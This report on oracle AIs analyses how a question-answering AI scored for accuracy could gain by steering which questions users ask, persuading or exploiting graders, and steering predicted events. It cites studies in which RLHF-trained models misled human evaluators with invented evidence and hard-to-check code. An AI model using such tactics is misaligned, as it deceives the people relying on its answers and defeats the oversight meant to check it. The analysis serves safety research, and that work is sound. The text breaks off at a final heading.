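# How a question-answering AI can gain by influencing its questioners and its graders

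## An AI that is scored on the accuracy of its answers

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. People then decide what to do with its answers. Developers want those answers to be accurate, so they score them for accuracy and train the oracle to score well. But the oracle can also raise its score without knowing more, if its answers help to bring about easier questions, a more generous grader, or events that match its predictions.

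An AI restricted to answering questions is called an oracle AI, a term that the entry *Oracle AI* on the web forum LessWrong credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined the design in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals. A general solution had proved harder to find than expected, and restricting the system to answers was a narrower target. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for thinking such a system safer: it affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can avoid giving it long-term goals. Its answers could still help a trader, a doctor or a minister.

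Researchers are still developing this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" whose only actions are to compute probabilities for answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops that proposal. It distinguishes between honestly predicting what will follow from an action and making a prediction in order to influence what follows, although the two can look identical from outside.

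The design's weak point is that even a perfectly confined oracle gives answers that affect the world, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one possible output that would lead people to release it. The problem with scoring arises even without these assumptions, as long as the oracle is scored and people read its answers.

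### From question to grade

A scored oracle sits in a loop with five steps.

1. The asker, a person or a program, chooses a question.
2. The oracle gives an answer, often a probability, and the asker reads it. Other people may read it too.
3. The readers react. They buy, sell, prepare, give up or do nothing.
4. Someone records an outcome and settles the prediction against it. This step is the resolution.
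5. The grader, again a person or a program, turns the answer and the outcome into a score.

The score is then used to train the AI or to decide which system to keep. The asker picks the next question with the earlier answers in mind.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a version of this loop that runs automatically every day. Programs collect around two thousand candidate questions from 72 websites and keep 500 of them, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will fall between 84 and 85°F. At 20:00 a language model searches the web and states a probability for each. At 20:30 the next day another program looks up what happened, computes the rewards and updates the model. If the source website has not yet published a usable result, the question is not scored. The grade therefore depends on the published record of an event, which usually but not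 always matches what happened.

Readers' reactions to a forecast hardly affect the temperature in Dallas, and some training set-ups prevent them from affecting the outcome at all. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model on 7,076 questions about news events that were already over, so no forecast could change the outcomes. The model received only articles from before a cutoff date, and a separate resolver settled each question from later articles without access to the forecast. In daily use, people consult an oracle about things they can still affect, so its answers can change the outcomes.

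Some answers can't be graded against an outcome in time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of how best to secure a healthy climate a hundred years from now. Nobody can wait a century to grade the answer, so a person has to judge it by how good it seems, and the loop goes directly from reading the answer to grading it.

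### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (r − y)², where r is the probability that the oracle reports for the event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster with no skill who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, so 0.25 is a useful reference point.

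The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gave to what happened. Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. With natural logarithms, a report of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. A report of 0 for an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues avoided that by confining reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible score in their experiment was about −6.9. Developers also train ordinary language models to maximise the logarithmic score, because the cross-entropy loss they minimise is its negative, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

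Both are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, a rule might give a reported probability r a score of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. With a true probability of 0.7, an honest report scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of complete certainty scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts proper rules with the standard reward for training reasoning models, which depends only on whether the answer is right, not on stated confidence.

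That the Brier score is proper takes three lines of algebra. Let q be the true probability of the event, given the information available when the oracle answers. The event happens with probability q, and the loss is then (1 − r)². Otherwise the loss is r². So the expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
= r² − 2qr + q
= q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The oracle chooses r, which appears only in the term (r − q)². This term is smallest when r = q, where it equals zero. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so r = q is again the single best report.

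The term (r − q)² is the expected loss that a dishonest report adds. It also penalizes sincere mistakes, since the grader can't tell why a report was off. If q is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Exaggerating the report to 0.9 adds 0.04 and brings the expected loss to 0.25, the same as for a noncommittal report of 0.5.

The other term, q(1 − q), measures how hard the question is, and honesty does nothing to reduce it. The logarithmic score has a counterpart that behaves in the same way. For an oracle that reports the true probability every time, the expected losses are:

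| True probability of the event | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss (score with the sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

By this measure, an oracle that honestly reports 0.5 for coin tosses has an expected loss of 0.25. An oracle that reports 0.6 for events whose true probability is 0.9 does better, with an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

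An oracle can legitimately lower the difficulty term by knowing more. If it assigns 50% to every question in a batch, then reads a news report that moves half of them to 90% and the other half to 10%, its expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09. This is the improvement developers want. But the average score improves by the same amount if the asker replaces the 50% questions with questions about things that are 90% certain anyway.

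Forecasting scores are close enough together that a shift toward easier questions can matter. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster that answered 28.5% to every question would have had an average Brier score of about 0.204. Training improved their model's average from 0.186 to 0.165. A forecaster answering coin-toss questions would improve by about as much, without learning anything, if someone replaced 13 of every hundred with questions whose answer is 90% certain.

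People treat a proper score as a measure of honesty because, in most training, the oracle can't change how hard its questions are. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on the negative Brier score, contains the usual argument that the shortfall from the best achievable score is the discrepancy between the report and the true probability, so maximising the score amounts to closing that gap. The argument is sound when the best achievable score is constant, as it is in *AlphaBet*, where the questions come from a fixed distribution and have already resolved. Once answers can affect later questions or events, the best achievable score varies with what the oracle says.

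Numerical answers have the same structure. If an oracle predicts a quantity such as a share price and is penalized by the squared error, its expected loss is the variance of the quantity plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this rule and note that it leads the oracle to answer with the mean because the oracle cannot influence the variance. Their design prevents that influence by grading only answers that nobody reads.

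### Control incentives

To find out where an answerer could gain by changing something, it helps to draw what causes what. Everitt and various co-authors use causal influence diagrams for this purpose. Such a diagram has a node for the decision, a node for the utility (here, the grade), further nodes for everything else that matters, and arrows for causal influence. For an oracle that people read, the important chain is

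answer → readers' reactions → outcome → grade

together with a second arrow that runs straight from the answer to the grade, because the grader compares the answer with the outcome. The straight arrow is the one that designers have in mind when they set up the scoring. Training on past events leaves it in place and removes the arrow from the answer to the readers.

The central concept in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is the instrumental control incentive. Roughly, there is an incentive to control a variable X if, under the best available policy, changing the decision's effect on X while leaving its other effects as they were can change the expected utility. The paper proves that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision, through X, to the utility. A 2020 preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control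 and Impact*, used the shorter name "control incentive", which this report adopts below.

An AI has a control incentive over something only if controlling it would improve the AI's score and the AI's decision can affect it. A forecaster scored on predicting rain has no control incentive over umbrellas or the rain. The forecast affects how many people carry umbrellas, but umbrellas don't affect the score. The rain does affect the score, but the forecast can't change the rain. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a case that meets both conditions, in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The prediction is correct, and the system's answer influenced its own grade by affecting the company.

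Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the diagrams have limits. A path means that some assignment of numbers to the diagram would produce an incentive, but not necessarily that the actual numbers do. The method also doesn't measure how strong one incentive is relative to another, which has to be calculated from the scoring rule.

A control incentive also doesn't show that an oracle is manipulating its readers. The incentive is a property of the set-up, and an obscure oracle with ten readers has the same diagram as one that every bank consults. To be able to push a company into bankruptcy, an oracle needs readers who trust it, and it needs to know, or to have found by chance in training, how they will respond to a given answer. Even an oracle with both the incentive and the ability may not choose its answers for their effects.

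Researchers disagree on that last point. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on safety frameworks, treat a trained system as if it were still maximising its training reward after its parameters are frozen and rewards have stopped, and they defend this as a good model for predicting behaviour. Bengio and colleagues think the right kind of training can prevent a system from behaving this way. In their proposal, every update depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and the effects of the system's deployed answers are never used as a reward. They concede that choosing among versions of a predictor by their measured error after deployment would create pressure for the predictor to influence the world.

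A proper scoring rule does not determine what training will produce either. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model under five different strictly proper rules, all of which give the best expected score for honest reporting, and the five resulting forecasters behaved differently. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies ran from 0.043 under the logarithmic score to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on reports near 50%. The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the theoretical optimum was a poor guide to how well calibrated each model became. Whether training produces systems that seek influence is also an empirical question.

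The oracle's incentives also depend on how far ahead it looks. A per-question, or myopic, answerer chooses each answer only for the score on that question. Armstrong and O'Rourke require something like this for one of their designs, because an oracle with a stake in later rewards might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. In the diagram, a per-question answerer has a single utility node, the current grade, so it gains nothing from a path that runs through the next question to the next grade. It can still gain from the path through the bankrupt company, because that path begins and ends within one question.

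An AI can get an undeserved score in three ways. Question shaping means giving answers that change which questions the asker poses later, or how hard they are. Grader influence means giving answers that raise the grade without being more correct. Event steering means giving answers that change the predicted event, the record of it, or when someone settles it.

A private tutor could use all of these methods. Suppose a school pays her a bonus for accurately predicting which pupils will pass their exams. She can be so unhelpful about borderline pupils that parents ask her only about those whose results are certain. She can word a forecast so that the head teacher counts it as right whatever the result. Or she can tell a wavering pupil that he will fail, so that he stops revising and fails. The first and third methods lower q(1 − q), because the parents ask more predictable questions and the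 pupil's result becomes more predictable. The second changes how the head teacher marks her forecast without changing the odds.

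## Gaining by getting easier questions

The tutor who is unhelpful about borderline pupils improves her record without having to misstate a probability, because parents stop bringing her the hard cases. An oracle can gain in the same way if its answer to one question affects what the asker wants to know next, since this can affect the next question and therefore the next grade.

Suppose a restaurant owner consults an oracle every day. An answer can change her next topic. If the oracle says confidently that the fish supplier will deliver on Friday, she stops worrying about suppliers and asks about the weekend's bookings instead. An answer can also change her wording. She asks whether a new dish will be popular, the oracle gives the chance of selling at least ten portions in a week, and she asks the same thing about later dishes, although almost any dish would sell that many. A muddled answer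 about whether the chef will resign may discourage her from asking about staff. Advice can also make the owner more predictable. If she follows advice to place a standing weekly order, anyone can predict how much fish she will buy next month.

The standing order is close to event steering, because the oracle influences something it later predicts. But the oracle gains only on the later question, so a per-question answerer gains nothing from the standing order or from the owner's new topics and wording.

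An early statement of the problem came out of a 2019 contest in which Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. One entry proposed an oracle that predicts what a human would answer if the human could consult the same oracle on smaller subquestions. A reader worried that the oracle might answer the subquestions in a way that made the human's final answer easier to predict. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that this would not matter if the oracle answered each question only to maximize its reward on that question. He added that if the oracle had a stake in its wider performance, it would have an incentive, even without subquestions, to answer question 1 in a way that got it an easier question 2. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* credits the critique to Christiano, with a prize of $50.

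The reader who had raised the worry about subquestions also pointed out that influencing the next question changes the mix of questions but doesn't improve the oracle's performance on any particular one. An oracle that aimed to do well on a fixed range of questions would therefore gain nothing from this influence. Christiano asked in reply whether the first answer couldn't affect both the second question and its correct answer. In the restaurant example, the standing order affects both.

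### Adding up the scores

What an oracle gains from later questions depends on how it combines their scores. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, points out that training on past data does not determine how it will do this. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all the predictions it will ever make can behave in training exactly like one that minimises its total inaccuracy. Once answers can affect later questions, the first does best with a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones, while the second does best if the asker stops asking or, failing that, asks only easy questions.

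The table compares three streams of questions for an oracle that always reports the true probability. Accuracy on a question here means 1 minus the Brier loss.

| Questions | Total accuracy | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions with a true probability of 70% | 79 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 10 questions with a true probability of 90% | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 question with a true probability of 70% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

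An oracle that maximises total accuracy does best with the hundred questions, one that minimises total error does best with the single question, and one that minimises average error does best with the ten easy ones. None of these measures depends on whether the asker needed the answers.

The difference comes down to a constant. Suppose each question earns c minus its Brier loss, and the oracle adds up the results. One more question with an expected loss of ℓ changes the total by c − ℓ. If c is 1, every extra question helps, since an honest answer never has an expected loss above 0.25. If c is 0, every extra question hurts unless its answer is certain. For an average, suppose that the oracle has answered n questions with an average loss of A. One more question changes the average by

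(ℓ − A)/(n + 1)

so it helps only if ℓ is below A. In other words, the average works like a sum in which c always equals the record so far. As the record improves, fewer and fewer questions are easy enough to help.

The constant has no effect on which report is best for a given question, so a developer who only checks that a scoring rule is proper will not notice it. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and neither is the negative Brier score that *AlphaBet* uses as a reward. If an oracle adds up either of these, extra questions can lower its total but never raise it, whereas they can raise the total of an oracle that gets a point for each correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. When the number of questions is fixed in advance, as in the daily loop that Han and colleagues built, the constant stops mattering and an oracle can gain only from easier questions.

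Rubi and Johannes considered other ways of weighing later predictions, including various weighted averages of accuracy. They concluded that each one still gives the oracle a reason to influence how many questions people ask or how easy those questions are, even if doing so makes its current answer less accurate.

### When a worse answer now pays

Suppose the true probability that the fish arrives on Friday is 70%. If the owner hears 70%, she will probably ask next whether a second supplier could step in, which is 50% likely. If she hears 90%, she is more likely to ask whether Saturday's large party will turn up, which is 95% likely.

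An honest answer about the fish has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, and a report of 90% adds 0.04. The question about the second supplier has an expected loss of 0.25. The question about the party has one of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Replacing one with the other therefore saves 0.2025. If the exaggeration raises the chance of the easier question by δ, the oracle comes out ahead when

0.2025 δ > 0.04

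which means that δ has to be at least about 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Raising the chance that the owner asks about the party from 30% to 50% just about covers the cost. If the exaggeration settles the matter completely, so that an honest answer always leads to the supplier question and an exaggerated one always leads to the party question, the expected loss on the two questions together falls from 0.46 to 0.2975. The owner now has no backup and a 30% chance of having no fish.

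Smaller exaggerations need much less influence over the questioner to be worthwhile, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Reporting 80% adds 0.01 to the penalty and is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the easier question by 5 percentage points. Reporting 75% adds 0.0025 and is worthwhile at just over 1 point. Suppose each percentage point of exaggeration makes the easier question k percentage points more likely. An exaggeration of d then reduces the later penalty by 0.2025kd and adds d² to the current one, so the best choice is d = 0.101k. If k is 1, the oracle does best by reporting about 80%, which reduces its total penalty by about 0.01. If k is 0.1, it does best by reporting 71%, which reduces the total by 0.0001. An oracle that counts later scores therefore has some reason to exaggerate whenever it has any influence over the questioner, but if that influence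 is weak, the best exaggeration is too small to matter to the owner.

An oracle can influence its owner in some ways without worsening its score. The Brier score covers only the reported probability, but a real answer usually comes with other text. An oracle can report an honest 70% and then mention the Saturday party, or omit that a second supplier exists.

The 20-point figure applies to a single later question. If the owner's change of topic lasts for ten questions, each as easy as the one about the party, an increase of 2 points is enough. The objective also matters when the exaggeration affects how many questions she asks. The next table gives the smallest increase in probability at which the AI gains by reporting 90%. For the average-loss objective, the table assumes a long record with an average loss of 0.15.

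| What the exaggeration makes more likely | Total accuracy | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% question in place of a 50% question | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| One extra 95% question | 4 points | never pays | 39 points |
| One 50% question fewer | never pays | 16 points | 40 points |

An oracle scored on total accuracy therefore has the most to gain from getting the asker to come back, while one scored on total error does better if she leaves.

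Real askers sometimes give an oracle far more influence than this, because people often ask questions to make a decision, and many decisions have a cutoff. If the owner looks for a second supplier only when the chance of delivery is below 80%, then a report of 80% is certain to remove the harder question, at a loss of 0.01. A doctor who orders further tests only above a certain level of risk gives an oracle the same kind of opportunity.

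The oracle can't influence which questions it gets if the asker works through a prepared list, or if a third party sets the questions without reading the answers. Even when answers affect the next question, they may only change the order. If the owner is going to ask about both the second supplier and the party before Friday, the oracle gains nothing by getting one of them asked first. The oracle also needs to know, or to have picked up in training, which question tends to follow which answer.

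An owner who keeps records can also detect repeated exaggeration. If the oracle reports 90% for fifty deliveries that each have a 70% chance of arriving, about 35 will arrive instead of the expected 45, and she will start to discount its forecasts. Her records protect her less well against an occasional lie told when her next question matters most.

### Forecasters who skip questions

Human forecasters can get an easier set of questions by leaving the hard ones unanswered. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out when this improves a forecaster's score on websites where volunteers choose which questions to forecast. If an event's true probability is q, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is above 0.09 whenever q is between 10% and 90%. A forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should therefore skip every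 such question to protect her average, even if she knows the probability exactly. If she has answered ten questions and adds an honest forecast of 70%, her expected average worsens from 0.09 to about 0.101.

Some forecasts are certain to worsen a forecaster's average loss, whichever way the event turns out. Suppose her average so far is 0.09. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so any forecast between 30% and 70% has a loss above her average. A forecast of 40%, for example, has a loss of at least 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen prove that such a range exists for every forecaster who has so far done better than always answering 50%.

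As with an oracle, changing the objective changes the problem. Some platforms use relative scores, which compare a forecaster with the crowd. If a platform averages these scores, forecasters have little reason to answer questions on which the crowd is already confident. A forecaster who knows that an event will not happen gains almost nothing by saying so when the crowd's forecast is 5%. Adding up the scores instead removes this reason to skip questions, but it encourages forecasters to answer everything. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who knows nothing about a question then does at least as well by copying the crowd's average as by leaving the question blank. On Metaculus, a forecasting site whose points also reward answering many questions, one of the two, a top-50 forecaster there, judged that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median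 forecast without any thought.

Sempere and Lawsen don't think skipping questions is always harmful, since it may lead forecasters to spend their time where they can add something. But people who run forecasting platforms usually want answers to hard questions, and skill at finding easy ones doesn't help them.

Forecasters on these sites choose among questions that other people have already written. An oracle has to answer every question it gets, so it can get easier ones only by causing the asker to pose different questions. This takes more ability than recognising and skipping a coin toss, because the oracle has to predict how a particular person will react to a particular answer. It may also have to give a less accurate forecast to bring about the change, whereas a forecaster can skip half the questions on a site and answer the rest honestly.

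The harm to the asker is also harder to notice. When a forecaster skips a question, everyone can see the blank, and the site can insist on an answer or ask someone else. But when an oracle's answer leads the restaurant owner to drop the subject of suppliers, her record contains only questions that she chose to ask, with good scores on them. Nothing in it shows that she might otherwise have asked about a second supplier. Requiring an answer to every question doesn't help, because the oracle did answer every question she asked.

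An oracle that can decline to answer without penalty is in the forecaster's position, and the calculation for skipping applies to it directly.

### Whether answers change what people ask

An oracle can gain this way in practice only if its answers noticeably change what people ask later. Recent studies of chatbots and recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or products to show each user, give some idea of how large such changes are. These studies measured changes in people, and the systems they examined were not oracles trained to be accurate, so they help estimate how much an answer might influence people, but not whether any system would use that influence.

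The most informative experiments concern whether people come back. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a human.

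A gap of 25 points is larger than the 20 needed in the restaurant example. But judging from the group sizes, about 68% of the people who got an AI had wanted one from the start, as had about 62% of those who got a human. So the overall share choosing an AI hardly rose among people who had talked to one, and most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and then preferred humans. Still, among people who had originally wanted a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human. The comparison is also between an AI and a person, whereas an oracle's leverage is the difference between two of its own possible answers.

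In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues also asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. This suggests that what people discuss with the same AI can affect whether they want to return to it. The result also partly answers the objection that people's choices straight after a five-minute chat reflect only a fresh impression. However, the researchers set the topics, and a system would have to steer people towards personal matters itself to gain from the effect.

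An assistant can also reduce the number of requests it gets. *Is That Clear?* (2026) examined assistants that ask users clarifying questions before making a recommendation. Participants who answered them wrote fewer follow-up requests, spent less time checking the responses, and more often accepted them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more satisfied. An assistant scored on total error would do better because it had fewer follow-up requests to answer, and a developer who looked only at satisfaction would see nothing wrong.

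Evidence about the topics themselves is weaker. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in the users' messages, then arranged the concepts in a tree with related ones close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were, from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). Their main analysis covered concepts to do with morality, politics or religion. The website switched to a newer version of GPT on three dates for which they had data, and the trend in diversity bent downwards each time.

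The rest of the results are mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A narrower range of topics also doesn't necessarily mean easier questions, since someone might ask only about close elections, whose outcomes are very hard to predict accurately.

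*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes evidence that recommender systems can lead each person to explore more while concentrating the whole population's demand on fewer items. An oracle with many askers could therefore face a more uniform set of questions even if every asker explored more. The paper also explains that the question is hard to settle because studies of real users tend to be short and depend on what platforms allow, while simulations depend on their assumptions.

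People can also become easier to predict as a group. Qiu and colleagues give a mathematical model of how this might happen, with one AI and N − 1 people who are all estimating the same quantity. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's stated belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their new, more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. If

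(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group fails to converge on the truth and becomes confident in a wrong estimate. With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough. Below the threshold, everyone's own observations eventually win and the group finds the right answer.

An oracle would benefit from this because opinions are easier to predict when people agree. Suppose the asker wants to know what a randomly chosen member of a group thinks about an issue. If the group is evenly split, an honest answer has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If nine in ten members agree, the expected loss is 0.09, whether or not they are right. The model does not reward the AI for bringing about agreement. It also leaves out fact-checking and other independent sources of information, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge would pull people away from a shared error.

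How long these changes last matters, since an oracle gains more from a shift that affects ten questions than from one that affects a single question. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 American adults, gives a reason to expect short-lived effects. People who talked through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal concerns than people who used a non-interactive AI, but the shift had receded by the next task. Participants did carry words and meaning from their conversations into advice they wrote afterwards, which is some support for the idea that an answer can affect how people phrase things later.

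*PRISM-X* (2026) compared the same people's use of language models in November 2023 and September 2025. The share who used them daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and three-quarters used them more often than before. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that two years of much heavier use did not leave most people wanting a noticeably different kind of AI, although people easily agree with their own old statements, and their general views about good AI behaviour may stay the same while the questions they ask change completely.

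A system that keeps learning from its users can prolong the effects of a temporary change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender system learned from that behaviour and kept showing them a different mix of content after the campaign ended. As a result, users' engagement with the platform stayed higher, which the organisers had not intended.

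## Gaining by influencing whoever or whatever grades the answer

An oracle that influences its grader gains on the answer it has just given, whereas one that shapes questions has to wait for the next question to gain. Even a per-question answerer therefore has a reason to influence its grader. The tutor's ambiguously worded forecast was an example of this.

Suppose a museum asks an oracle whether a particular artist painted an unsigned picture. No event will settle the question, so a curator reads the oracle's answer and argument, then marks the answer right or wrong. The oracle can persuade him to accept a wrong answer. It can also favor answers he can't check, for instance by resting its case on layers of paint that only a laboratory could examine. Over time it can change what he believes or wants. If its answers lead him to trust brushwork over documents, or to enjoy hearing that his own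 guess was shrewd, he will mark later answers differently. If the museum replaces him with a program, the oracle can exploit the program's regular errors, such as a tendency to give long answers high marks.

Changing the curator's general standards mostly raises scores on later questions, so it mainly benefits an oracle that counts later scores. The other forms raise the score immediately. Pressure on an outside source that records an outcome, such as a weather station, counts as event steering because it changes the facts the grader looks up rather than his judgement of the answer.

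A clear argument for the right artist also sways the curator, as the museum wants. But an oracle that argues well for the right artist may argue just as well for the wrong one.

### Why knowing more is not enough

Suppose the curator finally decides yes or no, and the museum applies the Brier score to the probability r that the oracle reported. Let g be the probability that he decides yes after reading the answer. By the same algebra as before, the expected loss is

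g(1 − g) + (r − g)²

The score now depends on g instead of the true probability q. If the oracle can't affect g, the score rewards an accurate forecast of the curator's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

Say the oracle knows for certain that the artist did paint the picture, but the curator has only a 30% chance of agreeing. If the oracle reports 100%, its expected loss is 0.70. If it reports 30%, its expected loss is 0.21. If it argues for the wrong answer, lowers the curator's chance of agreeing to 5%, and reports 5%, its expected loss falls to about 0.05. It would do equally well by raising that chance to 95% and reporting 95%. The score gives the oracle no reason to prefer the true answer, so it will argue for whichever answer is easier to convince the curator of.

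Now suppose the museum finds the artist's signed receipt and scores the answer against it. An oracle that knows the truth can report it and get a loss of zero, which is the lowest possible, so it can't do better by persuading anyone. When a record that the oracle can't affect settles the question, an oracle that knows enough gains nothing by misleading anyone.

Many developers train on approval alone, without probabilities. The oracle then does best by giving a wrong answer whenever the grader is more likely to approve it than the right one, even if the oracle knows which is right. Knowing the grader well helps the oracle predict which answer the grader is more likely to approve.

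Answers that the grader can't check need not even be false. Suppose the curator approves 90% of right answers that he can check and 20% of wrong ones. If a share p of the oracle's checkable answers are right, he approves

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

of them. An oracle that is right 70% of the time gets 69% approval. If he also approves 85% of answers that he can't check, because they sound expert and nothing contradicts them, the oracle has to be right about 93% of the time before it does better with checkable answers. If he approves 92% of uncheckable answers, even an oracle that is always right does better by giving those.

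So a great deal depends on how often graders reject right answers and accept wrong ones, and on whether training makes them accept wrong ones more often.

### Training on people's ratings

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and are small and old by today's standards.

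One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward that imitated people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. A second model wrote programs to solve coding problems, each of which came with an average of 34 tests. The researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

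They then hired people to evaluate answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the full passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

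| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that evaluators became worse at judging wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, they did worse than random guessing after training.

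Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible people don't explain it either, because the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups.

The trained models had become better at producing the signs of correctness that a hurried reader relies on. When they argued for a wrong answer, they invented more believable evidence, quoted the passage more selectively and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, so evaluators fell back on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and an evaluator could easily find its fault.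 The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on recorded correctness (whether the answer was right or the program passed every test). Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in accepted wrong answers was much smaller. This comparison is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem. Training on recorded correctness also resembles using the receipt in the museum example, where the oracle could gain only by being right.

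The study gave evaluators only three minutes, which is short for a long passage, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better. The models were also weak and often may not have known the right answer, so the experiment can't show that a model that knew the answer would have withheld it. However, the models misled the human evaluators without ever training on their verdicts. They had learned to satisfy an automatic stand-in for human judgement.

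Developers may also struggle to notice the change. One detection method, which reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When the researchers tried the method on the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance.

### When the user is the grader

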